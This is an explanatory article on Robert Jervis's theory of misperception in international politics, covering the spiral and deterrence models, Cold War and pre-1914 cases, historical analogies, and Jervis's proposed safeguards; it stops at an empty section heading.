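# Robert Jervis's theory of misperception in international politics

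## The Cold War dispute behind the theory and the spiral and deterrence models

Robert Jervis (1940–2021) was an American political scientist who studied how leaders form beliefs about other states and why those beliefs go wrong in recurring ways. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968), a research note in the journal *World Politics*, proposed fourteen hypotheses about the errors governments make in interpreting one another. His book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* followed in 1976, and Princeton University Press published a second edition in 2017. A misperception, in this literature, is a mistaken belief about another actor's intentions, capabilities, actions or view of oneself. Jervis used "intentions" broadly to mean the ways a state expects to act across a wide range of future circumstances. Few governments have detailed plans for most of those circumstances,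 and some do not know what they would do.

Jervis's theory grew out of the American debate in the late 1940s, early in the Cold War, over how to handle a Soviet Union that most Americans found threatening. One side wanted more arms and stiff diplomacy, the other wanted conciliation, and both hoped to avoid war. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalled that he favored firmness then and for many years afterwards. In *How I Got Here*, an autobiographical essay, Jervis (2020) added that he began comparing the two positions "with a strong bias toward deterrence" and came to have more sympathy for the other view as he read more theory and history. He also recalled there that as a child he pestered his parents about what the United States should do when Soviet forces shot down American planes, which he took to be innocent but which were on spying missions, as Moscow had said.

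### The spiral model

The spiral model starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, traced the dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. Even leaders who are sure that a neighbor is peaceful today cannot be sure about its future leaders, nor can they make binding promises about their own successors. So they arm, which usually gives them some ability to threaten others.

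All of this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, and Glaser and Andrew Kydd have built versions of the model in which leaders reason correctly throughout. Jervis was interested in the errors that make matters worse than the dilemma alone would.

Suppose there are two status quo states, which mainly want to keep what they have. The leaders of the first fear what the second might do, so they enlarge their army. They know they have no plan to attack, and they assume the other government knows it too. This assumption illustrates Hypothesis 12 of the 1968 article, that people who are not trying to hide their intentions tend to think others see those intentions accurately. But the second government can see only the larger army, so it arms in turn. Because the first state's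 leaders believe nobody has any reason to fear them, they take this response as evidence that the rival is hostile, and they arm again. The second government reasons the same way. After a few rounds, each believes it faces an aggressor and can cite a record of behavior to support that belief.

Jervis borrowed part of this from the historian Herbert Butterfield, who had written that a person feels his own fear vividly but cannot enter into the other side's "counter-fear". Self-regard is also an obstacle, because understanding how a rival sees one's policy may require accepting an unflattering picture of oneself. Following the historian Raymond Sontag, Jervis gave the example of worsening relations between Britain and Germany before the First World War, when the British disliked thinking of themselves as selfish and the Germans disliked thinking of themselves as aggressive. One retired British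 official, Thomas Sanderson, did manage to see Britain from a rival's point of view. He wrote that to a foreigner the British Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", screaming whenever anyone came near, but he convinced few of his countrymen.

MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* gives two possible sources of spirals besides psychology. First, schoolbooks and patriotic speeches leave a population unaware of the injuries its country has done to others, so foreign complaints look like malice. Second, leaders may wrongly expect a threatened state to give in, when threatened states more often resist. Whatever the source, the model implies that a government should reassure its rival and be ready to make concessions, because threats increase the hostility they are meant to stop.

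### The deterrence model

The opposing account begins with an aggressor, a state that wants to expand and will exploit weakness. Its leaders make a demand, and the defending government concedes, hoping to satisfy them. The aggressor concludes that pressure works and demands more. Eventually the defender decides that it has given enough and threatens war. Because the defender has conceded before, the aggressor does not believe the threat and goes too far, and war follows. The MIT handout points out that this sequence contains two misperceptions, while the spiral contains one. The defender wrongly expects concessions to bring better behavior, and the aggressor then wrongly expects the defender not to carry out its threat.

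In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis wrote that one actor deters another by convincing him that an action's expected punishment outweighs its expected value. The expected punishment depends on how much the target thinks the punishment would hurt and how likely he thinks it is. On the deterrence account, each concession makes punishment seem less likely to him.

The standard example is the 1930s, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler and then fought him anyway. Jervis's reading of September 1939 differs slightly from the usual one. He argued that Hitler expected the two countries to fight over Poland but doubted that they would keep fighting once it had fallen, and thought Britain in particular would make peace. A threat to declare war was therefore of limited use, because Hitler had already allowed for a short war. Jervis thought Chamberlain, the British prime minister, might have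 done better to explain why he had abandoned appeasement (the policy of concessions) and why Britain would have to go on resisting even if the military situation was bleak. The British did not try this, because their resolve seemed obvious to them. The mistake described in Hypothesis 12 therefore causes trouble in both models, because leaders can overestimate how visible their determination is as easily as how visible their peacefulness is.

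Jervis wrote of "deterrence" or "deterrence theory", and later writers added "model" to match "spiral model". He also criticized the theory. In *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, Jervis (1979) complained that it did not explain how a state might change an adversary's motives and did not deal with rewards. Changing motives and offering rewards are the tools that someone who fears a spiral most wants to use.

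### A disagreement about the Soviet Union

The main spiral theorists of the 1960s were Charles Osgood and Amitai Etzioni, while Kenneth Boulding and J. David Singer were less central to the group. Scholars variously attributed their dispute with deterrence theorists to differences in moral values, methods of analysis, or general views of international politics. In 1968, Jervis rejected all of these explanations and wrote that the two sides disagreed because of "differing perceptions of Soviet intentions". Deterrence theorists saw the Soviet Union as an aggressor, while spiral theorists saw it as a basically status quo power that behaved aggressively because it feared the West. Jervis complained that the spiral theorists offered little or no evidence for their view. If either camp had changed its mind about Soviet intentions, it could have adopted the other's policy without giving up any of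 its beliefs about how threats work.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that conciliating an aggressor costs 80, that needlessly threatening a fearful state costs 20, and that the right policy in either case costs nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is an aggressor. Then:

- the expected cost of conciliation is 80*p*
- the expected cost of firmness is 20(1 − *p*)

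The expected losses from conciliation and firmness are equal when *p* is 0.2, so firmness is the better choice once the chance of facing an aggressor exceeds 20%. An adviser who puts that chance at 10% expects a loss of 8 from conciliation and 18 from firmness, and recommends conciliation. A colleague who puts it at 40% expects losses of 32 and 12, and recommends firmness. They share a theory and a set of values, but they disagree about policy because they estimate that chance differently.

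The example is also relevant to Hypothesis 8, that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Jervis argued that this happens because some officials regard suspicion as their job, many leaders think it safer to assume the worst in doubtful cases, and people who feel harmless find it hard to believe that they frighten anyone. But he added that leaders would not necessarily serve their own values by correcting the tendency, because the two errors are not equally harmful. A leader in the example who correctly puts the chance of aggression at 30% will still choose firmness, which has an expected loss of 14, against 24 for the alternative. This leader treats a probably peaceful state as a danger without misperceiving it. A hostile policy is therefore weak evidence that leaders believe the other state is hostile, and showing misperception requires finding out what they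 actually thought.

The result depends heavily on how much harm is assigned to each outcome. If a needless spiral could end in nuclear war, and its harm is therefore also set at 80, the threshold rises to 50%. The calculation also treats the rival's character as fixed. A spiral theorist would not accept this, because in the MIT handout's version of the model, a state frightened or angered by punishment may widen its aims.

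In 1968 Jervis supported Hypothesis 8 only by writing that there "seem to be" more cases of leaders wrongly expecting hostile acts than of leaders lulled by a future aggressor. He gave no count, and a count would be hard to make because it requires knowing what the suspected state really intended. Later researchers have approached the question indirectly. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that people perceive more threat when they feel their own country is powerful, though one might expect the strong to feel safe. In an experiment on Americans, rising power increased perceived threat relative to declining power. In the published documents of American Cold War diplomacy, a greater sense of American power went with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer used a time-pressure experiment,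 a survey of thinking styles, a text analysis of Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that intuition favors standing firm and retaliating, while careful thought leans toward diplomacy. This fits poorly with the view of deterrence as the cool-headed option. It does not show that the intuition is wrong, and the three researchers suggest that it may have served people well in the evolutionary past.

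### Did Germany want war in 1914?

The First World War has long been the main example for the spiral model, as the 1930s have been for deterrence. In the familiar account, the powers armed and formed alliances out of fear, misread one another, and stumbled into a war that none of them wanted. Keir Lieber challenged this account in *International Security* in 2007. Drawing on newer histories, he argued that German leaders knowingly chose war. In his view, they wanted to dominate the continent, expected a long and bloody struggle, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would strike first. Jack Snyder replied in the same journal the next year, defending an explanation based on insecurity, in which German leaders feared Russia's growing strength and preferred to fight before it was too late.

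The dispute is partly about documents and partly about how to classify a preventive war. A government that starts a war because it fears its position in ten years is acting aggressively from a motive that is at least partly defensive. Jervis took up this difficulty in 2001, noting that many Germans before the war believed their country had to choose between world power and decline. Leaders who think a state must grow or decay cannot be secure while accepting the status quo, and a rival's reassurances will not help much. The MIT handout has a related category, the "neurotic Wilhelmine" state (after Kaiser Wilhelm II), which commits aggression without seeing itself as an aggressor. It suggests that appeasement may be safer with such a state, because its leaders will not take a concession as proof that the other side has recognized their aggression and lost its nerve.

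Lieber's argument seriously weakens the simple story in which everyone wanted peace. It does less to weaken the narrower claim, which Jervis made in 1968, that Britain and Germany misread each other in the years before the First World War. Jervis did not think the larger question was settled. He wrote that since scholars could not agree on whether that war came from a security dilemma, it would hardly be surprising if they disagreed about the Cold War.

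### Jervis on the Cold War

Jervis tested the Cold War case himself in the 2001 article, by which time Soviet documents had been opening to researchers for a decade. He first set out what they should find if the conflict had been a security dilemma. Leaders on both sides should have been preoccupied with defense, regretted the rivalry, and passed up chances to expand unless their security seemed to depend on it. Fear of being exploited, more than the disputes themselves, should have been the main obstacle to settling disputes. Behavior alone could not show whether the conflict was a security dilemma, because hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile acts.

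The Soviet side mostly fails this test. Stalin probed for gains in northern Iran and Turkey and approved North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. He held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance, and Jervis thought it clear that he approved the attack only because he was convinced the United States would not fight. Both points favor the deterrence model. Concessions could not easily have reassured Stalin either, because he regarded rivals as mortal threats and needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. His successors were less fearful, but the idea of a status quo made little sense to them. Khrushchev insisted to Kennedy at Vienna in 1961 that communism would spread because history was moving that way, and that trying to prevent it would make conflict inevitable.

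American leaders fit the test better, though not completely. They would gladly have kept the world as it was, but they did not think this possible, so they set out to reduce Soviet power, a goal included in an official 1948 statement of aims. Jervis judged that their motives were defensive but that the effect of their policy was hard to distinguish from expansion. He called the result a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might give up expansion in return for safety, but nothing achievable can make them safe. He concluded that the root of the conflict was "at best" a clash of social systems, and that even the best diplomacy would probably not have ended it.

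This surprised people who knew him for the spiral model. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, remembers rereading the article several times and then asking Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not. The article does allow that parts of the conflict were security dilemmas. Jervis found that from the mid-1960s, when each side could answer a nuclear attack in kind, both governments built more weapons because they feared falling behind, and had little hope of using superiority to extract concessions. In Europe the Soviet army was larger than it needed to be and arranged for attack, although he saw no reason to think that Soviet leaders after 1950 ever seriously contemplated an unprovoked invasion. Western governments assumed the worst and expanded their nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. A defensive posture would have made both sides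 safer, as Gorbachev later recognized. The spiral model largely fits these parts of the Cold War but does not explain the larger conflict.

The article also weakens the distinction on which the two models rest. More recent research on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 indicates that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which is an offensive motive, although each side had seemed to want only to keep the other in check. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which are defensive aims. Whether he counts as an aggressor therefore depends on how far back one traces his reasons. Jervis also wrote that some states are so insecure that conciliating them is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. For policy, then, *p* in the earlier calculation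 should be the chance that conciliation will fail, whatever the rival's motives. That may be well above the chance that the rival is an aggressor.

He never regarded his answer as final. In the 2020 essay he wrote that his conclusions about the Cold War "remain fluid".

### Experiments in China and the United States

Historical cases do not settle whether people reason as the spiral model requires. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this with a survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States, which let them study both sides of one rivalry. They looked for security dilemma thinking, in which people treat their own country's actions as defensive and fail to realize how the other side perceives them. They found evidence of it in both countries, and it was particularly strong among the Chinese respondents.

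They also tested a common remedy, getting people to consider the other side's point of view. This changed which policies respondents preferred, but it often pushed them toward escalation. Spiral theorists have generally expected it to reduce tension, since someone who understands that a rival is afraid should stop reading its moves as malice. The likely reason for the shift toward escalation is close to what Jervis said about the two camps in 1968. A person who already thinks the rival is ambitious will consider its point of view and see opportunities for conquest. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, likewise warns against treating empathy as a safe cure.

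Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel survey experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars believe soften the security dilemma: the ability to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the other side facing the same dilemma. None of the prompts appeared to reduce the perceived threat easily. This casts some doubt on a line of argument that Jervis did much to start. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the dilemma varies in strength, and that cooperation is more likely when defense has the advantage over offense and when being exploited does little harm. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes much further than Bell and Quek and argues that great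 powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete because of it.

However, a survey prompt is a weak treatment, and its failure does not show that years of arms control or a visible change in military posture would also fail. Jervis's 1978 argument concerned what states can do to each other, which reading about nuclear weapons does not change. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, while his theory is about leaders. This difference may matter less than it seems, because in a separate review of 162 paired experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, Kertzer found that political scientists tend to overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

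## How prior beliefs, current concerns and remembered history shape what leaders see

The two camps in the Cold War debate drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet moves, which did not surprise Jervis. Hypothesis 1 of his 1968 article is that decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into their existing theories and images, and that those images largely determine what they notice. Hypothesis 1a is that a theory has more influence when the information is ambiguous and when people are confident that the theory is right. Evidence about other states' intentions is nearly always ambiguous and sometimes deliberately deceptive, so prior beliefs strongly influence foreign policy.

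### The playing-card experiment

Some of the best-known laboratory evidence for this comes from *On the Perception of Incongruity*, by the Harvard psychologists Bruner and Postman (1949). They showed 28 students five playing cards each through a tachistoscope, which flashes an image for a precisely set time. Between one and four of the five cards had the wrong color for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black three of hearts. Each card appeared three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on up to one second, and the students reported everything they thought they saw. They counted a card as recognized once a student had named it correctly twice in a row.

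On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize a trick card. They recognized every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognize about one trick card in ten even when they had a full second to look. All but one student at some point mistook a trick card for an ordinary one, seeing the red six of spades, for example, as a six of hearts or a regular six of spades. Half of them sometimes saw the trick red cards as an in-between color, such as purple, brown or "rusty black". Students were also slow to give up early guesses, and one called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

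Students recognized trick cards faster after seeing other trick cards. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognize a trick card when it was the first card they saw, 230 milliseconds after they had seen one trick card, and 84 milliseconds after two or three. Practice on normal cards gave no such benefit.

Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing the unexpected, and this is the part of their work most open to doubt. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one later attempt, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome, and quotes the finding as "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". Jervis's theory depends on a weaker claim, that people recognize expected things sooner than unexpected ones and sometimes mistake one for the other. The larger difference between the laboratory and foreign policy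 is that most of the students eventually identified the playing cards correctly, while leaders may never get a clear look at a rival's intentions.

### Why Jervis did not call this irrational

A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can make the same pattern on the retina of someone using only one eye. Jervis remarked that we would not accuse a person who guessed wrong of distorting the evidence. He thought such ambiguity was rare in vision but common in international relations, where people can study the same facts for a long time and still disagree, and no general rule shows who is correct.

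Jervis also compared leaders with scientists. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, which was impossible according to the accepted view. He crossed out one observation, put a question mark beside the other, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. An astronomer who stopped to investigate every odd reading would make no progress, even though ignoring this one looks like a bad mistake. Jervis drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that all research has its counter-instances, and concluded that one awkward fact should not overturn a well-supported theory.

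People tend to interpret new information so that it fits their existing beliefs, which psychologists call cognitive consistency. This is irrational only when the fit rests on psychological comfort rather than on logic and evidence. Jervis thought the spiral theorists were too quick to assume that it was irrational. When people in the West distrusted a proposal because the Soviets had praised it, Charles Osgood called this "psycho-logic" (the pull toward seeing good things as linked only with other good things). But anyone who believed the Soviets were aggressive had a good reason to be suspicious of what they praised.

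Jervis argued that Churchill handled evidence about Hitler much as Chamberlain did, although only Churchill was right about him. Both men fitted each Nazi action to what they already believed, and Churchill did not check whether the appeasers could explain it better than he could. Similarly, Robert Coulondre, the French ambassador in Berlin, saw the danger of a German agreement with Moscow partly because he had served there and was alert to the possibility, but he selected and interpreted information much as his mistaken British colleague Nevile Henderson did. Jervis added in a footnote that, to the extent that fear of war affected the appeasers' view of Hitler, their thinking contained some psycho-logic that their opponents' did not.

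In 1968 Jervis gave a small role to motivated bias, in which an error serves an emotional or political need. American officials badly misjudged the political climate in Cuba at the time of the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. Their belief that communist governments are unpopular could have caused this mistake by itself, although the mistake looks like wishful thinking. Jervis thought that expectations seem to matter more than hopes when the two clash. Americans in 1968 would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they took ambiguous evidence to mean that it was not.

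Jervis nevertheless proposes, in Hypothesis 2, that scholars and decision-makers are more apt to err by holding on to an established view than by being too willing to change it. He may well have been right, but the claim is difficult to check against history, because stubbornness attracts historians when it ends in disaster but tends to be remembered as good judgment when it turns out to be correct.

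### Finland in 1939

Consistency among beliefs is often reasonable. To spot the cases where it is not, Jervis suggested looking for beliefs that favor the same policy but have no logical connection. His main example was Finland in 1939, when the Soviet Union was demanding a military base on Finnish territory. The Finns had to judge how much agreeing would harm them and whether the Soviets would fight if they refused. Those who expected grave harm from agreeing also believed that the Soviets would withdraw the demand if Finland stood firm, while those who thought the concession would do little harm believed that the Soviets would fight if Finland refused.

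Neither group of Finns believed both that giving in would be disastrous and that refusing would bring war. Holding both beliefs would have forced them to weigh one terrible outcome against another, and both groups had arranged their beliefs to avoid that choice. Jervis saw similar patterns in American arguments over Vietnam and over a nuclear test ban. Supporters of the ban tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that further tests would bring few technical gains, and that a ban would improve the chances of peace.

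A suspicious pattern does not make the beliefs false. The Soviets did attack, and Jervis thought that the Finns who favored concessions were probably correct on both points. The Finns may not have been guilty of psycho-logic at all, because their two positions resemble the deterrence and spiral models. A Finn who saw the Soviet Union as an opportunistic aggressor would expect a concession to bring further demands and firmness to bring a retreat. A Finn who saw a frightened state trying to protect Leningrad would expect it to make limited demands but fight for them. In both cases, one belief about Soviet intentions connects the answers. Jervis accepted that theories of guerrilla warfare linked opinions in the Vietnam debate in a similar way, but he thought the links were too weak to explain how closely the opinions went together. He did not measure this, so the test is better for identifying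 beliefs to re-examine than for proving that anyone reasoned badly.

### Evidence that changes no minds

Jervis's Hypothesis 3 is that people absorb contradictory information into their existing image more easily when they get it bit by bit. Suppose a leader who believes a neighbor is peaceful receives ten reports suggesting otherwise. If they arrive one a month, the leader can overlook one, put another down to error, and treat a third as an exception. If all ten arrive together, it is much more obvious that they conflict with the old belief.

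The comparison with science is a weaker defense of the leader here. The ten reports contain the same information whether they arrive one at a time or all together, so someone who kept an accurate running total would reach the same opinion either way. The error comes from weighing each new report alone against the old belief, without counting the reports already dismissed. Jervis offered this hypothesis without an experiment or a historical case to support it, but it is plausible. It implies that an official who wants to change a leader's mind should save up the evidence and present it together.

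Hypothesis 14 concerns a different mistake, overlooking that evidence consistent with one's own theory may fit another equally well. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and both governments thought the sightings confirmed this. But the ships' course fitted an invasion of Norway just as well, because the early part of the route was the same, and the attack surprised them. Jervis did not consider their interpretation foolish, but he thought they should have been less confident in it, since the sightings could not favor either explanation until the two routes separated. The Germans made a similar mistake in November 1942, when they assumed that an Allied convoy in the Mediterranean was carrying supplies to Malta, though it was on its way to land troops in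 North Africa.

Jervis applied the same reasoning to Hitler. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, his demands were consistent with either unlimited ambitions or a wish to unite the Germans. His takeover of the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 (the 1968 article misdates it to 1938) could not be explained by a wish to unite the Germans, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him. On this account, they were slow, but they responded once they had evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations. Jervis wondered what they would have done if Hitler had left Czechoslovakia alone for a while and made his demands on Poland instead.

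### The warning to Pearl Harbor

How a person interprets a message depends on their settled beliefs and on their evoked set, the concerns active in their mind when the message arrives. The evoked set can change from one day to the next. For example, a walk home through dark streets feels different after a spy film. According to Hypothesis 5, misunderstanding is likely when the sender and receiver have different concerns and background information, and worse when each assumes the other shares the same background.

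Jervis took his main example from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. On November 27, 1941, Washington warned General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Officials in Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was preoccupied with sabotage and thought they meant that. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them easily, which made them easy targets for Japanese bombers on December 7. Officials in Washington did not realize how much the command in Hawaii worried about sabotage. They also wrongly believed that Short had received the intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages that showed a surprise attack was a distinct possibility.

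Nobody in this exchange was trying to deceive anyone, and the warning could have failed even if neither side had a mistaken theory about Japan. A few more words about what sort of hostile action to expect might have made it clear. Hypothesis 6 helps explain why officials leave such words out. People who have spent a long time on a plan or decision tend to think their message about it will be clear, because they know what to look for. For the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side could see them too.

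### Learning from the last war

To recognize a state as belonging to some category, a leader needs a concept of that category. Hypothesis 4 is that misperception is hardest to correct when the concept is missing altogether, as in China's image of the West in the mid-nineteenth century. It is easier to correct when people know the concept but do not think it describes anything real, and easiest when they accept that such things exist but do not think they are facing one. British and French leaders in the 1930s, for example, knew that a leader like Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one.

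Training supplies some of these concepts. In one experiment that Jervis cited, psychologists showed ambiguous pictures to beginning and advanced police students, and the advanced students saw more violence in them. He thought training might affect diplomats similarly. The permanent officials of the British Foreign Office were quick to see German aggressiveness before the First World War, and professional diplomats were more common among the opponents of appeasement in the 1930s. In his view, diplomats rarely mistook an aggressor for a status quo state but often mistook a status quo state for an aggressor, so these cases do not mean that they were better judges.

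International history is frequently the most direct source. Jervis listed several things that make a past event likely to come to mind, none of which depends on how closely it resembles the present one:

- how many similar cases the leader knows about
- how much the event mattered to the leader's country
- how deeply the leader was personally involved, especially if events later proved the leader right against many critics
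- how well the analogy fits the leader's other beliefs
- whether the leader knows of any alternative analogies

The events that most shape leaders' perceptions tend to be recent, costly ones they lived through. Anthony Eden resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938 over policy toward the dictators, and events vindicated him. Jervis thought this probably made him more apt to see a Hitler in later opponents such as Nasser, the Egyptian leader he went to war with over Suez in 1956. Levy notes in *Learning and foreign policy* that Truman invoked the lessons of Munich over Korea and that Kennedy invoked them during the Cuban missile crisis.

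Jervis objected that Hitler's career does not change the probability that some other state is an aggressor. This is slightly too strong, since a leader who had thought such people no longer existed would have learned something from the 1930s. But one case, however terrible, is poor evidence of how common aggressors are. Jervis reversed Santayana's maxim about forgetting history, suggesting that those who remember the past "are condemned to make the opposite mistakes". British and French leaders who believed that misunderstanding had caused the First World War tried patient diplomacy with Hitler. Their successors, who had watched that fail, were quick to liken the Soviet Union and China to Hitler's Germany. The First World War, the standard example behind the spiral model, and the 1930s, the standard example behind the deterrence model, have therefore both misled leaders.

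### Two tests: Vietnam and the small powers

In *Analogies at War*, Yuen Foong Khong (1992) examined whether leaders use historical parallels to reach decisions or only to justify them to the public afterwards. He studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then to send large ground forces to the South, using declassified records of private deliberations and interviews with former officials. He argued that analogies help leaders work out what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake, and which options are likely to succeed. He then checked whether the analogies could explain the particular options President Johnson chose, as well as the general decision to fight.

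Khong argues that the Korean War is the analogy that best explains Johnson's decisions in Vietnam. Officials drew from Korea the lesson that the United States should resist and could succeed, but also that it risked war with China, which had entered the Korean War after American forces advanced toward its border in 1950. Johnson intervened but raised the pressure gradually, and he turned down the heavier bombing that his military chiefs wanted. The Munich analogy can explain why he intervened but not why he showed this restraint. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, preferred to compare Vietnam with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but he persuaded few of his colleagues.

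Khong's later article *Beware of Munich* (2021) quotes a note that Johnson scribbled to himself while deciding: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield told him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich. Because the note was private, it is good evidence that the analogy was more than a way to sell the war. It is weaker evidence that the analogy caused the decision, since Johnson had other reasons to fight a limited war, including fear of the political damage from losing and a wish to protect his domestic program.

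In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994), Dan Reiter used a larger set of cases to study why some small powers in the twentieth century allied with a great power in peacetime while others stayed neutral. If leaders learn from experience, a country should keep its policy if it worked in the last world war and switch if it failed. Reiter counted neutrality as a failure if the country was invaded. For allied countries, he used population to compare wartime losses with gains in the peace settlement, a measure he admitted was crude. He also assumed that each world war displaced the lessons of earlier ones. He compared these predictions with those of balance-of-threat theory, the leading realist explanation, which holds that states choose allies according to the dangers around them.

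A country's own experience in the previous world war was a very strong predictor of whether it chose alliance or neutrality afterwards. The level of threat had only marginal effects, possibly in the opposite direction to the one balance-of-threat theory predicts. Reiter's book *Crucible of Beliefs* (1996) developed the argument and added case studies to the statistics. Reiter wanted to explain why Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined NATO while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. Germany had invaded the first three in 1940 despite their neutrality, and the other three had escaped invasion. Norway, which Jervis had mentioned in 1968, fits the theory especially well. It stayed out of the First World War, trusted neutrality again, and gave it up after the German occupation. The theory fails for Belgium in 1936, when the country broke off its alliance with France, mainly for domestic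 political reasons.

These results are strong evidence that experience drives policy, but it is less clear whether they show misperception. A country that has suffered an invasion may have learned something true about its location. But as Reiter pointed out, leaders would get a less biased lesson from the experience of all the small powers than from their own alone. Relying heavily on one's own war while paying little attention to present threats is what Jervis's account would predict.

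### Safeguards and the Iraqi tubes

Jervis suggested five safeguards against misperception. Leaders should know that their expectations affect how they read every report, and that a conclusion may seem obvious only because of what they already believe. They should be suspicious when beliefs with no logical link all support one policy. They should state their assumptions and predictions before events happen, so that they know what ought to surprise them. They should keep agencies from tying their identity and future to one picture of the world. He thought the CIA had tied itself to such a picture, since it would lose its special place in the government if espionage and covert action stopped seeming vital. Finally, they should have devil's advocates look for evidence in favor of unpopular views.

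Jervis thought devil's advocates would do better if they believed what they were arguing and had a stake in it. Several ships bound for Cuba in 1962 had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, which meant they carried something bulky but light. Jervis thought only someone trying to show that the Soviets would take great risks would have been likely to notice this and think of missiles.

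A more recent case shows how hard it is to make the safeguards work. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely casings for artillery rockets, because their dimensions matched those of a rocket Iraq already made and their walls were thicker than a centrifuge needed. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no revived nuclear program and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

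Like the German ships off Norway, the order for strong aluminum tubes was consistent with both explanations, so the useful evidence was in the details that fitted one better than the other. Recent history also encouraged the wrong interpretation. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much further along than American intelligence had realized, and analysts did not want to underestimate it again. Saddam Hussein's record made their suspicion reasonable, but their confidence was harder to justify.

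The American government had sincere dissenters in the Energy Department, whose specialists knew more about centrifuges than most of the people they disagreed with. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which set out the agencies' joint judgment, recorded their objection, but most agencies still treated the tubes as important evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. The Energy Department agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was doing so, which made its objection to the tubes easier to treat as a technical detail. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the claim about the tubes and the larger conclusion.

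Jervis had not promised that his safeguards would prevent such failures. He expected them to divert resources and increase dissension inside the government. He wrote that deciding whether their benefits outweighed these drawbacks would take a detailed study of how a government might carry them out, which he did not attempt in the 1968 article.

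## Recurring errors about adversaries and the link to Kahneman and Tversky

The errors described so far can affect almost any judgment, as the examples of the playing cards and Lalande's star illustrate. Jervis also described several errors that arise because officials know much more about their own government than about the one they are watching.

### Perceived centralization

Hypothesis 9 of the 1968 article is that people see other governments as more united, disciplined and deliberate than they are, which is known as perceived centralization. An official who has helped make policy knows how much of it comes from bargaining between departments, misunderstandings, and subordinates who ignore orders. When a foreign government acts, the same official sees only the result. Jervis thought that observers then construct a rational plan to explain the act, even though they know that such a plan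 would not explain their own government's policies. They also fit too many events into the pattern because they are reluctant to admit that some do not belong.

In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were competing for influence in Samoa, although both governments wanted to settle the dispute. Their agents there behaved provocatively and worsened the local conflict. Jervis wrote that each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each therefore believed that it was being friendly and that the other was being deliberately hostile. The German consul, Wilhelm Knappe, eventually went so far that Bismarck disowned his actions and recalled him.

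Samoa also illustrates Hypothesis 7, that actions meant to project a certain image may fail because they do not turn out as planned. Jervis's other example was the German and British attempt to limit bombing. It failed partly because neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither government realized what its raids were hitting. Perceived centralization makes such accidents more dangerous. If a bomb meant for an airfield lands on houses, people who assume the crew was competent and obeying orders will conclude that someone meant to hit the houses.

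The tendency also appears in domestic politics. Jervis noted that Democrats and Republicans in the United States House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united. They cannot both be right, so at least one party must be mistaken. The error is rarely this easy to identify in foreign policy, because governments sometimes do follow a plan and may find it convenient to blame subordinates for actions they ordered. Jervis supported the hypothesis with examples, which show that the error happens but not how often.

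### Errors that come from unequal knowledge

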